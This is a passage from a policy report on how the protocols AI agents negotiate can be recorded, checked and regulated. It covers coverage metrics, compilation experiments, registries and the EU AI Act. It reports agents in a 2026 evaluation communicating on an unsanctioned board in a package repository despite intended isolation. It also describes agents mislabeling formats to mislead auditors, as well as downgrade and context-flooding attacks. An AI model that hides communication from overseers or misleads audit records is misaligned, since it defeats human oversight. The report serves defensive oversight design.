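Natural-language messages are the most obvious gap in the records and the easiest to count, since a message in English under Agora has a null hash. Agents in Agora return to English when a routine fails unexpectedly, so coverage is lowest when something has gone wrong. A company whose records cover 95 per cent of its messages might find that most of the messages in a dispute are among the other 5 per cent. This gap matters less than it would for messages in a private format, because a person can usually read the English.

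Agents may also develop shorthand before they negotiate a protocol. In Agora's test, an assistant waited until its fifth exchange with a server before negotiating. By the fourth, Alice might write "London 27/9?" and Bob might reply "rain, 11, 12". Software would classify these messages as natural language because their protocol hash is null, but a reader still wouldn't know whether 12 meant millimetres or a percentage.

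Many pairs of agents would never get past this stage. If two agents negotiate after five exchanges and have *n* exchanges in all, their coverage can't exceed (*n* − 5)/*n*, which is 17 per cent for six exchanges and 95 per cent for a hundred. Company-wide coverage can be high even when most pairs have no document. Suppose nine pairs have five exchanges each, and a tenth has 955 and documents 950 of them. Coverage is then 95 per cent of exchanges but only one pair in ten. A regulator interested in unusual dealings between companies would learn more from the number of pairs with a document.

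Habits that agents develop after an agreement are harder to find. The weather document has no condition for fog, so Bob's model might begin to report fog as "cloudy" with a precipitation of 0.1. If Alice's model noticed the pattern, it could start warning customers about fog whenever it received that combination. Each reply would cite the right hash and contain only permitted values, so software would count it as covered and conforming. Such habits are unlikely with fixed routines, because Alice's code would handle 0.1 the same way every time. But Agora lets either agent keep using its model under an agreed format, and a model can infer meanings that the document doesn't define.

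Finally, agents may communicate through an undeclared channel. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The board was in a package repository, from which the agents could install software. Because OpenAI had declared no channel between the agents, it could have complied with a rule requiring it to document the protocols on declared channels by submitting an empty list.

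The incident also shows how hard it can be to count all the messages agents send, which is the denominator of coverage. OpenAI gave the investigators access on its premises and more than a thousand transcripts, but METR reports that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication. In the invented example, 1,000 further messages on an undeclared channel would cut the tour company's coverage from 70 to 35 per cent without changing any figure the company published. The company could look for unlogged messages by comparing its network traffic with its message logs. This would reveal a connection to an unknown server, but messages left in a package repository would probably look like ordinary software installation.

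Records can also miss traffic when companies connect two protocols through a bridge, a program that takes a message under one and issues a request under the other. *AgentRFC* describes formal models of five such combinations, in which the bridge's operations fell outside the audit records of both protocols. These were models, not measurements of working systems, but the gap is plausible because each protocol's designers wrote rules only for their own side. The study also found that none of the agent protocols it examined for completeness requires a comprehensive audit trail. For many systems, then, nobody has to keep the list of messages needed to calculate coverage.

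### Why one document can produce different programs

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so it may write different routines from the same document on two runs. Most differences are harmless. For example, one version might call a variable `temp` and the other `t`, but both would give the same replies.

Differences between routines matter when the document leaves a decision to the programmer. The weather document specifies precipitation as a number in millimetres. If Bob's database has no figure for the day, one routine might reply with 0, another might leave the field empty, and a third might report a failure. Replying with 0 is the worst choice because Alice would tell the tour guide to expect a dry day. But the document doesn't clearly forbid it, so Bob's company could argue that its routine conformed.

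The routine also has to connect the format to the agent's own tools, which the document doesn't describe. If Bob's database stores inches, the routine must convert them. Even if the model interprets the protocol correctly, it could still misread the database.

Human engineers face the same difficulty, and they wrote the two 5G programs whose behaviour differed. Dang and colleagues trace the problem to how 5G standards are written. A formal notation defines what each message looks like, while ordinary prose describes what a device should do with it. A valid message can therefore arrive in a situation that the prose doesn't cover. The weather document has the same division, with a precise template for the JSON and a few words of English about what the values mean.

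### The DelftClaw experiments

Emilov's bachelor's thesis (Delft University of Technology, June 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far such programs differ. It describes DelftClaw, a system in which agents send each other protocol documents and each agent's model turns the document into Python code, a step Emilov calls compilation.

Every document has a fixed structure. It names the protocol, lists the messages and their fields, explains in prose how to handle each message, and describes what the agent must remember between messages. It ends with worked examples that the code must reproduce. An agent adopts the protocol in four steps:

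1. It checks that the document has all the required sections.
2. It converts the text to a standard form and computes the hash that names the protocol.
3. Its model writes the code in a restricted subset of Python that has no access to files, the network or other processes.
4. It runs the worked examples and adopts the protocol only if the code passes all of them.

If an example fails, the agents go back to plain messages. Emilov calls such documents self-verifying because they contain the means of checking an implementation, so no outside body has to certify it.

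The experiments used four protocols of increasing difficulty. The simplest, echo, returns whatever text it receives with an exclamation mark added. The others handle content, payments and file transfers, and the last must reassemble a file from several parts and check its hash. Three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, wrote the code. Each was run at three temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

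In the first experiment, the documents were fixed and Emilov had a hand-written program for each. The models compiled every document ten times at every setting, producing 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 360 programs. To compare them, Emilov ran the programs as neighbours on a network and sent them scripted messages, first an ordinary exchange and then inputs chosen to test the limits of each message handler. Two programs agreed *functionally* if the parts of their final state that the document defined were the same. They agreed *representationally* only if all their stored data was identical, byte for byte.

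All 360 programs passed their worked examples and functionally matched the hand-written version, regardless of temperature. The source code differed in between 3 and 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the protocol and the temperature, so the programs were not all copies of one memorised program.

The second experiment is closer to negotiation because the models wrote the documents as well, either from scratch or by extending an existing protocol. They produced 720 documents. The model that wrote each document compiled it twice and a different model compiled it once, for 2,160 compilations in total. Between 84 and 89 per cent of these loaded and passed their own examples. Emilov had no hand-written version to compare the programs with, and so measured whether they agreed with one another. The table gives functional agreement in both experiments.

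| Protocol | Fixed document, against the hand-written program | Model-written document, same model | Model-written document, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 100% | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 100% | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 100% | 79% | 24% |

Emilov concludes that "A single-model community is safe", while a mixed one should expect trouble with the hardest protocols. "Safe" seems too strong for file transfer, where about one same-model pair in five behaved differently. Two companies dealing with each other are likely to use different models, as Alice and Bob did, so the last column matters most for negotiated protocols. The share of pairs that behaved alike did not fall for payment when the models differed, but it fell from 79 to 24 per cent for file transfer.

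Agreement between two programs also doesn't prove that they follow the document, because both can make the same mistake. When they disagree, one may have violated the document, or the document may allow both readings, and the experiment doesn't separate these cases. The difference would matter in a dispute, because a company whose program followed a permitted reading has not broken the agreement. It is unclear whether the second experiment counts programs that failed their own examples as disagreements. If it does, the percentages understate agreement among programs that agents would adopt.

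The contrast between the experiments suggests that much depends on the document. When the texts were fixed and had hand-written programs behind them, even the cheapest model reproduced the intended behaviour every time. The programs still differed in what they stored, which Emilov attributes to looseness in the documents and not to the models. For file transfer, the stored data matched the hand-written version exactly in none of Haiku's programs, 23 per cent of Sonnet's and 70 per cent of Opus's. The programs gave internal fields different names or added details. These differences never reached the other agent, so they did not disrupt communication. They would be more of a nuisance to an auditor comparing what two companies' agents had stored about the same exchange. Emilov suggests that a stricter document format would remove the differences, but has not tested this.

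This is a student's project, and the evidence is narrow. All three models come from one company, so the experiments don't show how a Claude model and a GPT model would fare with the same document. Emilov wrote both the reference programs and the test scenarios, so they cover only the behaviour that Emilov thought to test. No more than three agents ran at once. But the thesis measures something that most work on agent protocols assumes without measuring, and Emilov published the code and the result of each run so that others can repeat the experiments.

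### When people write the specification

Software still differs from its written specification when experienced engineers write both. *AgentRFC* extracted 37 rules from the eight documents in the MCP specification and labelled each one compulsory, recommended or optional. It turned such rules into formal models of the protocols and used a program to search for sequences of steps that would violate a security principle. It then replayed those sequences against real software, running 42 tests on the reference software kits for two protocols and on official reference servers.

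MCP's reference kit did not sanitize tool outputs, which the specification requires. It also omitted a related check that the specification recommends, in which the client validates a tool's results before passing them to the model. Developers treat a reference kit as a guide to the specification, so software built on the kit is likely to have the same omissions.

The study's classification of failures would also be useful to anyone auditing negotiated protocols. It distinguishes between specifications that are too weak, sound specifications that the software breaks, ambiguous text, and errors in the researchers' own model. Only software that breaks a sound specification is clearly a failure of conformance. To fix a weak or ambiguous rule, a company has to change the document, because rewriting the software would not help.

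The results are preliminary. The researchers have withheld details of some faults until the developers can respond, and they give no overall conformance rate. Each finding applies only to the version of the specification they tested. Bob's routine has fewer rules to break because a weather format is much simpler than MCP, but many more people read MCP's code.

A larger study does give a rate of inconsistency, but for a different kind of document, the short description that an MCP server publishes for each of its tools. A model chooses a tool from this description because it can't see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code and found that 9.93 per cent, or about 1,900, were inconsistent. Most often the description included something the code didn't do. A small fraction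 of the servers accounted for most of the inconsistencies, which is another reason for auditors to sample each source separately.

A language model made these comparisons, so the rate is an estimate. To reduce bias, Shi and colleagues asked the model once whether the description matched the code and once whether it didn't, and had it weigh the two arguments when the answers conflicted. The rate probably doesn't carry over to negotiated protocols, because a tool description is looser than a protocol document and nobody has to implement it. But the causes could. Some developers had changed the code without updating the description, and Bob's company could do the same with a routine.

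One of their examples is a tool described as a way to look up the weather. Its code also saves the city in a search history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Bob could do all of this while returning three correct fields to Alice. Every message would conform to the protocol document, which covers only what passes between the agents. A high conformance rate is therefore no evidence that a company handles customers' data properly.

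Even when software follows its document exactly, a message can obey the document and still carry a meaning that the document does not state.

### Which checks help?

Agents and auditors can run examples before using a protocol, validate messages while using it, and afterwards compare the messages with what happened. The table applies these checks to some faults in the weather service.

| Fault | Examples in the document | Validation of live messages | Comparison with outcomes |
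|---|---|---|---|
| Bob replies "foggy", which the document doesn't permit | Only if an example involves fog | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Bob sends inches instead of millimetres | Yes, if an example starts from a known database entry | No | Yes, over many days |
| Alice and Bob mean different time zones by "that day" | Only if an example specifies the hours it covers | No | Perhaps, over many days |
| Bob's company introduces a faulty routine after the tests | No | Only if the fault affects the format | Yes, if it affects the figures |
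| The agents also use an undeclared channel | No | No | Rarely |

Examples take little effort to include, and they catch mistakes before they do harm. In the DelftClaw experiments, they would have kept out the 11 to 16 per cent of compilations of model-written documents that failed to load or failed an example. Emilov points out that Agora allows examples in a protocol document but doesn't require them. Emilov also finds none in ANP's design, although ANP's agents do agree on test data when they write their code. Keeping that data with the protocol record would take almost no extra work.

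Not every example can serve as a test. The one in the weather document gives figures for New York on a particular day, but a correct routine would return whatever Bob's database held for that day. A usable test would also have to specify the database entry, for instance that an entry of 0.5 inches of rain must produce a reply of 12.7. The examples in DelftClaw's echo document pair each text with the bytes that represent it, so "hi" becomes a length of two followed by two letters. The rule about adding an exclamation mark appears only in the prose, so a program that omitted it could apparently still pass.

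A model that misunderstands a protocol may repeat the misunderstanding in the examples it writes. One remedy is to have a second model compile the document before anyone adopts it, then run both models' programs on the same inputs. Different outputs mean the document needs rechecking, though they don't show which program is wrong. In DelftClaw's file transfers, this check would have flagged about three-quarters of the pairs from different models. It requires one more routine, which costs no more than a few cents for a simple service. The check still misses errors that the models share, such as when both assume Springfield is in Illinois.

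After the tests are over, a program can still check every live message against the document's list of fields, types and permitted values. The operator can record the messages that fail or block them. If the agents encrypt their traffic, the program must run at one end of the connection to read it.

Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, rebuilt the communication in a system of agents that searches for trading signals, so that every message became a structured record. One part of the record identifies and routes the message, another holds the content, and a third shows whether the message belongs to a confirmed or a provisional step. Software can check each record against its required structure and replay the sequence later. Replay would let an auditor of the weather service run old requests through Bob's saved routine and compare the results with the logged replies, provided that somebody had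 also kept the database as it was when the requests were made.

Li and colleagues describe their result as "auditability by construction, not an empirically stress-tested guarantee". They found that their system predicted the agents' later guidance just as well from free text with the same information. Structuring the messages made them easier to check but did not make their content more accurate.

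Validation has the same limit in the weather service, because 0.47 is a valid number. If 40 of the 665 apparently conforming messages in the first example gave rainfall in inches, a validator would report conformance of 95 per cent, although the true figure would be 625/700, or 89 per cent. Anyone who publishes a conformance rate should therefore state how they checked it. More detailed rules would help a little. A rule that "sunny" can't accompany 12 mm of rain might catch some errors, but would also reject accurate forecasts for a day with sunshine and showers.

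Comparing messages with outcomes can catch errors of meaning that the other checks miss. The tour company could compare Bob's forecasts with the rainfall a weather station later measured. One forecast of 0.47 on a day with 12 mm of rain might just be a bad forecast. But if the measured rainfall over a hundred days totaled about 25 times the forecasts, Bob was probably sending inches, since an inch is 25.4 mm. For payments, a single case may be enough, because the bank statement shows whether 500 meant dollars or cents.

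This check requires an independent source of facts, which some services lack. If an agent sends a score for how well a hotel suits a customer, no later measurement can establish what a score of 7 was supposed to mean. The check is also slow when outcomes vary as much as the weather does. By the time the tour company had its hundred days of rainfall measurements, its guides would have planned a hundred days of tours around the wrong figures.

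## How could software refuse undocumented protocols?

Software can check in milliseconds whether a message names a registered protocol document, and refuse the message if it doesn't. This rule would increase the share of protocols that are registered, because unregistered ones would stop working. It would do much less to make agents follow the registered documents, since an agent can name a document and then send messages that violate it.

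Software could apply the rule in four places: the agent that receives a message, the gateway (a server through which a company routes all messages to and from outsiders), the runtime (the software that executes an agent's code), and the organisation that issues the credential an agent uses to prove its identity.

| Place | Input | Check | Result of a failed check | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
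| Receiving agent | A message with a protocol hash | Does the hash belong to a registered document, and does the message fit it? | The agent rejects the message | The agent's operator and a registry |
| Gateway | Every message that enters or leaves the company | The same, as far as encryption allows | The gateway blocks the message | The company's network staff and a registry |
| Runtime | A routine, with a signed statement of the document it came from | Is the document registered, and does the statement match the routine? | The routine doesn't run | The suppliers of the runtime and of the software that builds routines |
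| Credential issuer | An operator's application or renewal | Has the operator filed the protocols its agent uses? | The agent gets no credential | The issuer, and every service that asks for credentials |

### The receiving agent

Suppose a registry gives a signed receipt for every document that agents file, and Bob has the registry's public key and its list of withdrawn documents. When a message arrives, Bob's software takes these steps:

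1. Read the protocol hash. If it is null, apply the operator's rule for natural language and stop.
2. If an earlier message with this hash has passed steps 3 and 4, go to step 5.
3. Take the receipt from the message, or request it from the registry. If there is no valid receipt, reject the message as unregistered.
4. Fetch the document and compute its hash. If the result differs from the hash in the message, reject the message.
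5. If the registry has withdrawn the document, or the document falls short of the operator's security minimum, reject the message.
6. Compare the body with the document's fields, types and permitted values. If it doesn't fit, reject the message.
7. Pass the body to the routine for that document.

In the first example, the agents have filed the Celsius version of the weather protocol under the hash H1. Alice sends H1 with a place and a date. Bob finds a valid receipt, downloads the text, and confirms that it hashes to H1. Bob then finds no problem with the document or the body and runs the routine. For the next message, Bob skips steps 3 and 4.

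Now suppose the two agents change "°C" to "°F" and file nothing. Alice sends the new hash, H2, with the same place and date. Bob's model helped write the new version, but separate code does the check, and negotiating a format doesn't register it. The registry has no receipt for H2, so Bob rejects the message at step 3. Alice can file the document and try again if Bob's reply explains the problem, but Agora's reply is only "rejected".

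The agents could also switch to Fahrenheit and keep sending H1. Every step would succeed, because 52 is valid in both versions. The check therefore catches agents that accidentally fail to file, but not a pair that deliberately misleads whoever reads the records.

Bob's company can introduce this check without asking anyone but the registry. It may not want to, though, because customers with unfiled formats could go to a weather service that doesn't check. If one company runs both agents, it can turn the check off at both ends.

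*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) requires a server to check the verb in each request, such as QUERY, against an approved catalogue and return error 459 if the verb isn't there. The server must also reject any agent that has no active record in a reachable registry. If the server accepts an agent's proposal for a new operation, it gives the agreement an identifier, records it in that agent's signed history, and refuses any other agent that presents the identifier.

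This is closer to compulsory filing than anything in Agora or ANP. But Hood postpones deciding whether such agreements should go into a transparency log until a future version. The catalogue also controls only verbs, not meanings. A general-purpose verb, EXECUTE, carries messages written under other protocols, so two agents could apparently put an undocumented format inside it and still pass. The draft comes from one company and expires on 30 December 2026.

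### Gateways, runtimes and credentials

A company with 500 agents could install one gateway instead of changing every agent. The gateway can run Bob's algorithm if it can read the messages. If agents encrypt their traffic end to end, they would have to leave the protocol hash unencrypted. *Foundation Protocol* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed wrapper for agent messages that carries routing details and references to policies, along with points where software enforces those policies. Agents in this design can also advertise hashes of their message schemas and supply the full text on request. If the wrapper included the protocol hash, a gateway could refuse unregistered formats, though it couldn't check whether the encrypted body matched the document.

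A gateway has no effect on messages that don't pass through it. These include everything a company's agents send to one another and anything they leave in a shared place, such as the package repository in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation.

A runtime could apply the rule to code instead of messages. The build software would give the model a registered document, hash the code that the model writes, and sign a statement linking that hash to the document's hash. The runtime would then refuse any routine without such a statement. Emilov's DelftClaw already refuses code that fails the document's own examples, so a check for registration would be a small addition. A cloud company that supplied the runtime could apply the rule even to an operator whose agents talk only to each other.

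The signed statement shows which document the model received, but not whether the code follows it. An operator could also write one general-purpose routine that reads its format from a settings file, so the routine's hash would stay the same for every format. If a model answers messages itself, as Agora allows, the runtime has no routine to refuse.

Credentials could cover those agents too. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that agents register through third-party registries and receive identifiers that work like licence plates, which others can trace to a responsible person or company when necessary. Riskier activities, such as opening a bank account, could require more information. The proposal doesn't require agents to file their protocols in order to register, but a registry could add that condition. It would affect only agents dealing with services that insist on credentials,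 because under the proposal each party decides whether to check them.

An issuer also deals with an agent only occasionally, while agents can agree on a format in seconds. If Alice's credential lasts a year, Alice could start using fifty unfiled formats the day after receiving it. Revoking the credential over one missing document would shut down everything else Alice does, so issuers would probably hesitate to do it. Hood describes a token that authorises a single action and by default expires after 30 seconds. If each token named a registered protocol, unfiled formats would stop working almost at once. But agents would have to contact the issuer before every action, and an outage at the issuer would stop them all.

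### How browsers came to refuse unlogged certificates

Web browsers have enforced a comparable rule for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority that browsers trust. In 2011 one authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Certificate Transparency was a response to this kind of failure. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, where domain owners can look for any they didn't request. Each log returns a signed receipt, and a browser that enforces the system refuses a certificate without enough receipts.

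*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describes how Google's Chrome browser introduced the rule in stages. From early 2015, Chrome stopped displaying a company's name beside the web address if the certificate lacked receipts. In 2016 it began blocking new certificates from Symantec, one of the authorities that had issued certificates improperly, if they lacked receipts. In late July 2018 it extended the block to all authorities' certificates issued after 30 April. Google had announced this last stage in October 2016 and later changed the date to support other browsers better, as Sleevi explained in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (2017).

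Certificate authorities responded more to deadlines than to announcements. Google published its plan for the first stage in September 2013, but most authorities didn't start putting receipts in the affected certificates until the month before that stage took effect. The later stages caused little disruption. In one week of September 2018, the rule applied to 42.6 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied.

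That measures how many websites had receipts, not how many bad certificates the logs exposed. The evidence on bad certificates is less exact, but Böck, in *Certificate Transparency Logging Is Now Mandatory*, credits the system with a major role in uncovering many mistakes by authorities. The logs also help people find faults in the logging itself. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, searched them and found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers would refuse. Most had used new logs that not every browser recognised yet. Google had added two of its own logs to Chrome 40 days late because somebody set a timer wrongly, and two others were missing from Apple's list. Even specialists with years of practice can therefore get a filing rule wrong, and only five of the 16 authorities had fixed their systems when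 Ayer published the results.

### Would the same approach work for agents?

The number of filings need not be an obstacle, because certificate authorities log billions of certificates a year. The larger difference is that no maker of agents is known to have the power over other makers that Chrome had over certificate authorities. Chrome had more than two billion installations, so certificates from an authority that ignored its logging rule would have failed for a large share of the public. Anyone with access to a language model can also build an agent that accepts any protocol, documented or not.

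A few authorities and hosting companies also did the work on behalf of millions of websites. Stark and colleagues contrast this with key pinning, an earlier security measure that each site owner had to set up separately. Few did, and Google decided to drop key pinning from Chrome. A filing rule for agents would therefore have a better chance if the common software libraries filed documents automatically.

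Even browser makers risked losing users by blocking sites. In 19 per cent of the 75 help-forum threads that Stark and colleagues reviewed, people noted that a site Chrome had blocked worked in another browser. An agent could switch to a less strict partner much faster than a person can install another browser.

A browser also acts for a visitor who had no part in the arrangement between the website and its authority. When Alice and Bob agree on an unfiled format, neither has the visitor's reason to refuse it, because both are trying to make it work. Gateways and cloud runtimes are most like the browser, because someone other than the two agents can control them. If one operator runs both agents, the gateway and the runtime, that operator controls all the software that could refuse the format, so only an inspection could enforce the rule.

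Secrecy is also a bigger problem for agents than for websites. A public website shows its certificate to every visitor, so logging reveals relatively little. Some owners still objected, partly because certificates can contain the names of internal servers. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) lists privacy, business protection and security as the main reasons not to publish. AWS (2018), Amazon's cloud business, let customers opt out of logging but warned them that Chrome would show errors. Unlogged certificates are still permitted, but they don't work in browsers that require logging. A similar compromise would suit agents. Two companies could keep a private format, but it would fail with any partner or gateway that required a receipt.

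Domain owners are the natural readers of certificate logs, since they can immediately recognise a certificate they never requested. Similarly, the tour company could search the protocol registry for records that name Alice and find formats that nobody at the company knew about, but only if the agents filed the records under a name the company could recognise.

### Talking an agent into a weaker format

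The downgrade attack that Wibowo and Polyzos describe can succeed with registered documents alone, so registration doesn't make a format safe. Suppose version 2.0 of a payment protocol requires a signature and a currency code, while version 1.0 requires neither. If a hostile agent claims to support only 1.0, and the registry hasn't withdrawn that version, the receipt is valid and the hash matches. An attacker who can alter messages in transit could do the same by deleting the stronger versions from the list one agent offers the other. Both agents can detect this tampering by signing the lists they sent and comparing them before they begin.

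The usual answer to a downgrade is a minimum that agents can't negotiate away. For example, an operator might require every payment message to have a currency code, a signature and a unique number that prevents anyone from submitting it twice. Step 5 of Bob's algorithm rejects any document without them, whatever Bob's model has agreed to. Hood's draft sets a minimum for encryption. Servers must reject unencrypted connections, and both sides must use TLS 1.3 or later, the standard that secures web traffic.

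The minimum has to be in code, not in the model's instructions. Wibowo and Polyzos describe context flooding, in which an attacker prolongs a harmless conversation until the model's safety instructions no longer fit in its working memory, then makes the harmful request. A long negotiation would be a good opportunity for this attack, and the model could lose a rule about signatures along with its other instructions.

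Agents can also remember the newest version they have used with each partner and refuse to use an older one without a person's approval. This protects established relationships, but at first contact there is no earlier version to remember. Anbiaee and colleagues list the lack of a baseline security policy and the lack of protection against a return to older versions among twelve weaknesses in agent protocols. They based their assessment on specifications and expert judgement because there were few public deployments to study, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

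A minimum will also turn away some honest partners with old software. But if an operator accepts English whenever structured formats fail, an attacker can get around the minimum by making the structured format fail. For payments, the minimum should therefore exclude free text.

### Delays, outages and emergencies

Agents that have just agreed on a format would have to file it before using it, and they might wait for hours if the registry published each document before returning a receipt. Certificate logs avoid this delay by returning a signed promise to publish soon. Checking the receipt is also fast, because a browser checks the log's signature without contacting the log. In Chrome this took a median of 1.1 milliseconds. Somebody still has to check later that the registry published each document as promised.

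A registry outage would stop new filings but would not affect formats already in use, provided that agents keep their receipts. The effect depends on how many receipts a message needs. The table assumes that each registry is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time and that registries fail independently.

| Receipts required | Time per year without new filings |
|---|---|
| From the only registry | 8.8 hours |
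| From both of two registries | 17.5 hours |
| From either of two registries | 32 seconds |
| From any two of three registries | 95 seconds |

Interruptions are shortest if the software accepts a receipt from either of two registries, but a single dishonest operator can then issue a receipt and never publish the document. Requiring receipts from any two of three registries adds about a minute of interruption a year, but two operators would have to collude to do this. For the same reason, Chrome's policy in 2018 required between two and five receipts, including one from a Google log and one from a log run by someone else.

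Registries can also lose the trust of the agents that rely on them. In February 2017 a cloud outage led a certificate log to publish two inconsistent versions of its contents, and Chrome stopped accepting its new receipts. An outside researcher's monitoring software caught the fault quickly, so it affected fewer than 2,000 certificates. The disruption could have been much worse with a more popular log. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified two particular logs in early 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular websites would have needed new certificates or receipts.

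Some messages are worth accepting even in an undocumented format. If the weather service changes its format on the morning of a flood, the tour company would rather have a warning in an unregistered format than none. Alice's software could pass the warning to a person and let no code act on it until Bob files the document. The exception has to be narrow, because people readily override security warnings. In that same week of September 2018, Chrome's users clicked through 49 per cent of warnings about missing receipts, compared with 28 per cent of all certificate warnings they could bypass. Automatic exceptions can also be too broad. Ayer says that Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing the logging rule once they are 70 days out of date. With a similar exception for agents, an operator could avoid the filing rule by never updating its software.

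A rule that covers only structured formats encourages agents to use English, because a message with a null hash needs no document or receipt. Agents could also send "rain, 11, 12" and label it as natural language. Software can't reliably distinguish such shorthand from a short sentence, but it can count messages. Bob's operator could, for example, let each partner send twenty messages a month with a null hash and require a filed format after that. Occasional customers would never reach the limit, and regular ones would save money by negotiating a format anyway. An agent could evade the limit by changing its name after every twentieth message, unless Bob required a credential traceable to its company.

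## What could a legal duty say, and what does existing law already require?

A company that controls the gateway, the runtime and both agents can switch off every software check. Outsiders then can't examine its protocols unless a law requires the company to record them and an inspector can look at the records. The documentation rules in the EU's AI Act don't mention negotiated protocols, but they are broad enough that a lawyer could argue they already apply.

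### What the AI Act's documentation rules cover

The rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product and affects safety, or because its provider intends it for a listed use such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. A weather agent would normally be neither, so the Act requires nothing of Alice and Bob here. It is less certain whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.

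Ranking job applicants for employers is a listed use. Suppose an agent doing this asks a college's agent for applicants' results, and the two agree on a format with a field called "grade". In Germany 1 is the best grade and in the Netherlands it is the worst, so an investigator who finds "grade: 1" in the log needs the protocol document to tell whether the agent ranked the applicant fairly.

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must also give authorities the information they need to assess compliance, and smaller companies may use a simplified form.

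Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. In the Act's original text, as given on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must explain in the general description how the system "interacts with, or can be used to interact with" other AI systems that aren't part of it. The provider must also describe in detail any "pre-determined changes" to the system, meaning changes planned in advance, and any relevant changes "made by the provider" during the system's life.

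The provider must keep all this at the disposal of national authorities until ten years after the system went on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. That suits a product better than an agreement, because the period runs from the system's release even if the agreement is made years later. If the recruitment agent goes on sale on 1 March 2028, the period ends on 1 March 2038. The provider could then discard the document for a format agreed in February 2037 after only 13 months, even if employers were still relying on it. Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how the documents will remain available if their keeper goes bankrupt, a problem that Agora and ANP don't address.

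None of this makes the documentation public. Article 21 lets an authority obtain it by making a reasoned request, and Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. These rules give no access to applicants, researchers or competitors.

The rules are also not yet in force. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. An amendment in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027.

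### Must a provider document a protocol that its agent agrees on later?

One argument for yes is that the documentation must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, and a negotiated format is a large part of how the recruitment agent interacts with the college's agent. A new format would make the old description incomplete, and the provider has to keep the documentation up to date. The documentation's purpose also supports a yes, because an authority can't assess whether the ranking was accurate if it can't read the grades.

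The case against is that Annex IV requires this information as part of "a general description", so a sentence explaining that the agent negotiates JSON formats with colleges might meet that requirement. The provision on later changes covers only changes the provider makes. Here an agent made the change while working for an employer, and the provider may not know about it. A widely used agent could also agree on hundreds of formats a year, and rules written for a product with numbered versions are poorly suited to that.

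A cautious provider could avoid the argument by planning for negotiation. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128*, makes an exception for systems that keep learning and adapt "how functions are carried out", if the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed.

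Negotiating a format fits that description fairly well, although the model need not change. The provider of the recruitment agent could specify that the agent may agree only on formats for courses, dates and exam results, must reject anything about health, and must handle worked examples correctly before using a format. Each new format within those limits would follow the plan. Accepting records of applicants' sick leave would fall outside it and could well count as a substantial modification.

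Establishing who made that modification is harder. Under the Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A related rule covers people who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that rule "not well-suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own autonomous behaviour". The same doubt applies here, because neither the provider nor the employer chose to collect sick leave records.

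CERRE also describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first gives each patient a risk score before surgery, and another uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the update on its own is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the anaesthesia system may be working outside the range its vendor validated. Agents that renegotiated the meaning of the score could cause the same problem even if each vendor's own file still met the requirements.

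The Commission may treat some groups of agents as one system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary by lawyers, the draft guidelines on classification assess agents together when they coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A format those agents used among themselves would then fall under the part of Annex IV that requires the provider to explain in detail how a system's components "build on or feed into each other", rather than the part on interactions with outside systems. The duty to document the format would be stronger, but it would be less clear who owed it if the agents belonged to different companies.

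The Act probably requires the provider to document that its agent negotiates formats, and the limits and checks on that negotiation, but not to add every format to the file. The words "made by the provider" are hard to reconcile with a broader duty. Under this reading, the investigator would not have the document that explains "grade: 1".

The Commission could take a different view in the guidelines it is preparing on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Article 11 also lets the Commission amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, so it could settle the matter more quickly by adding negotiated protocols to the list, without a new law. The addition would still cover only high-risk systems.

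### What official guidance on agents adds

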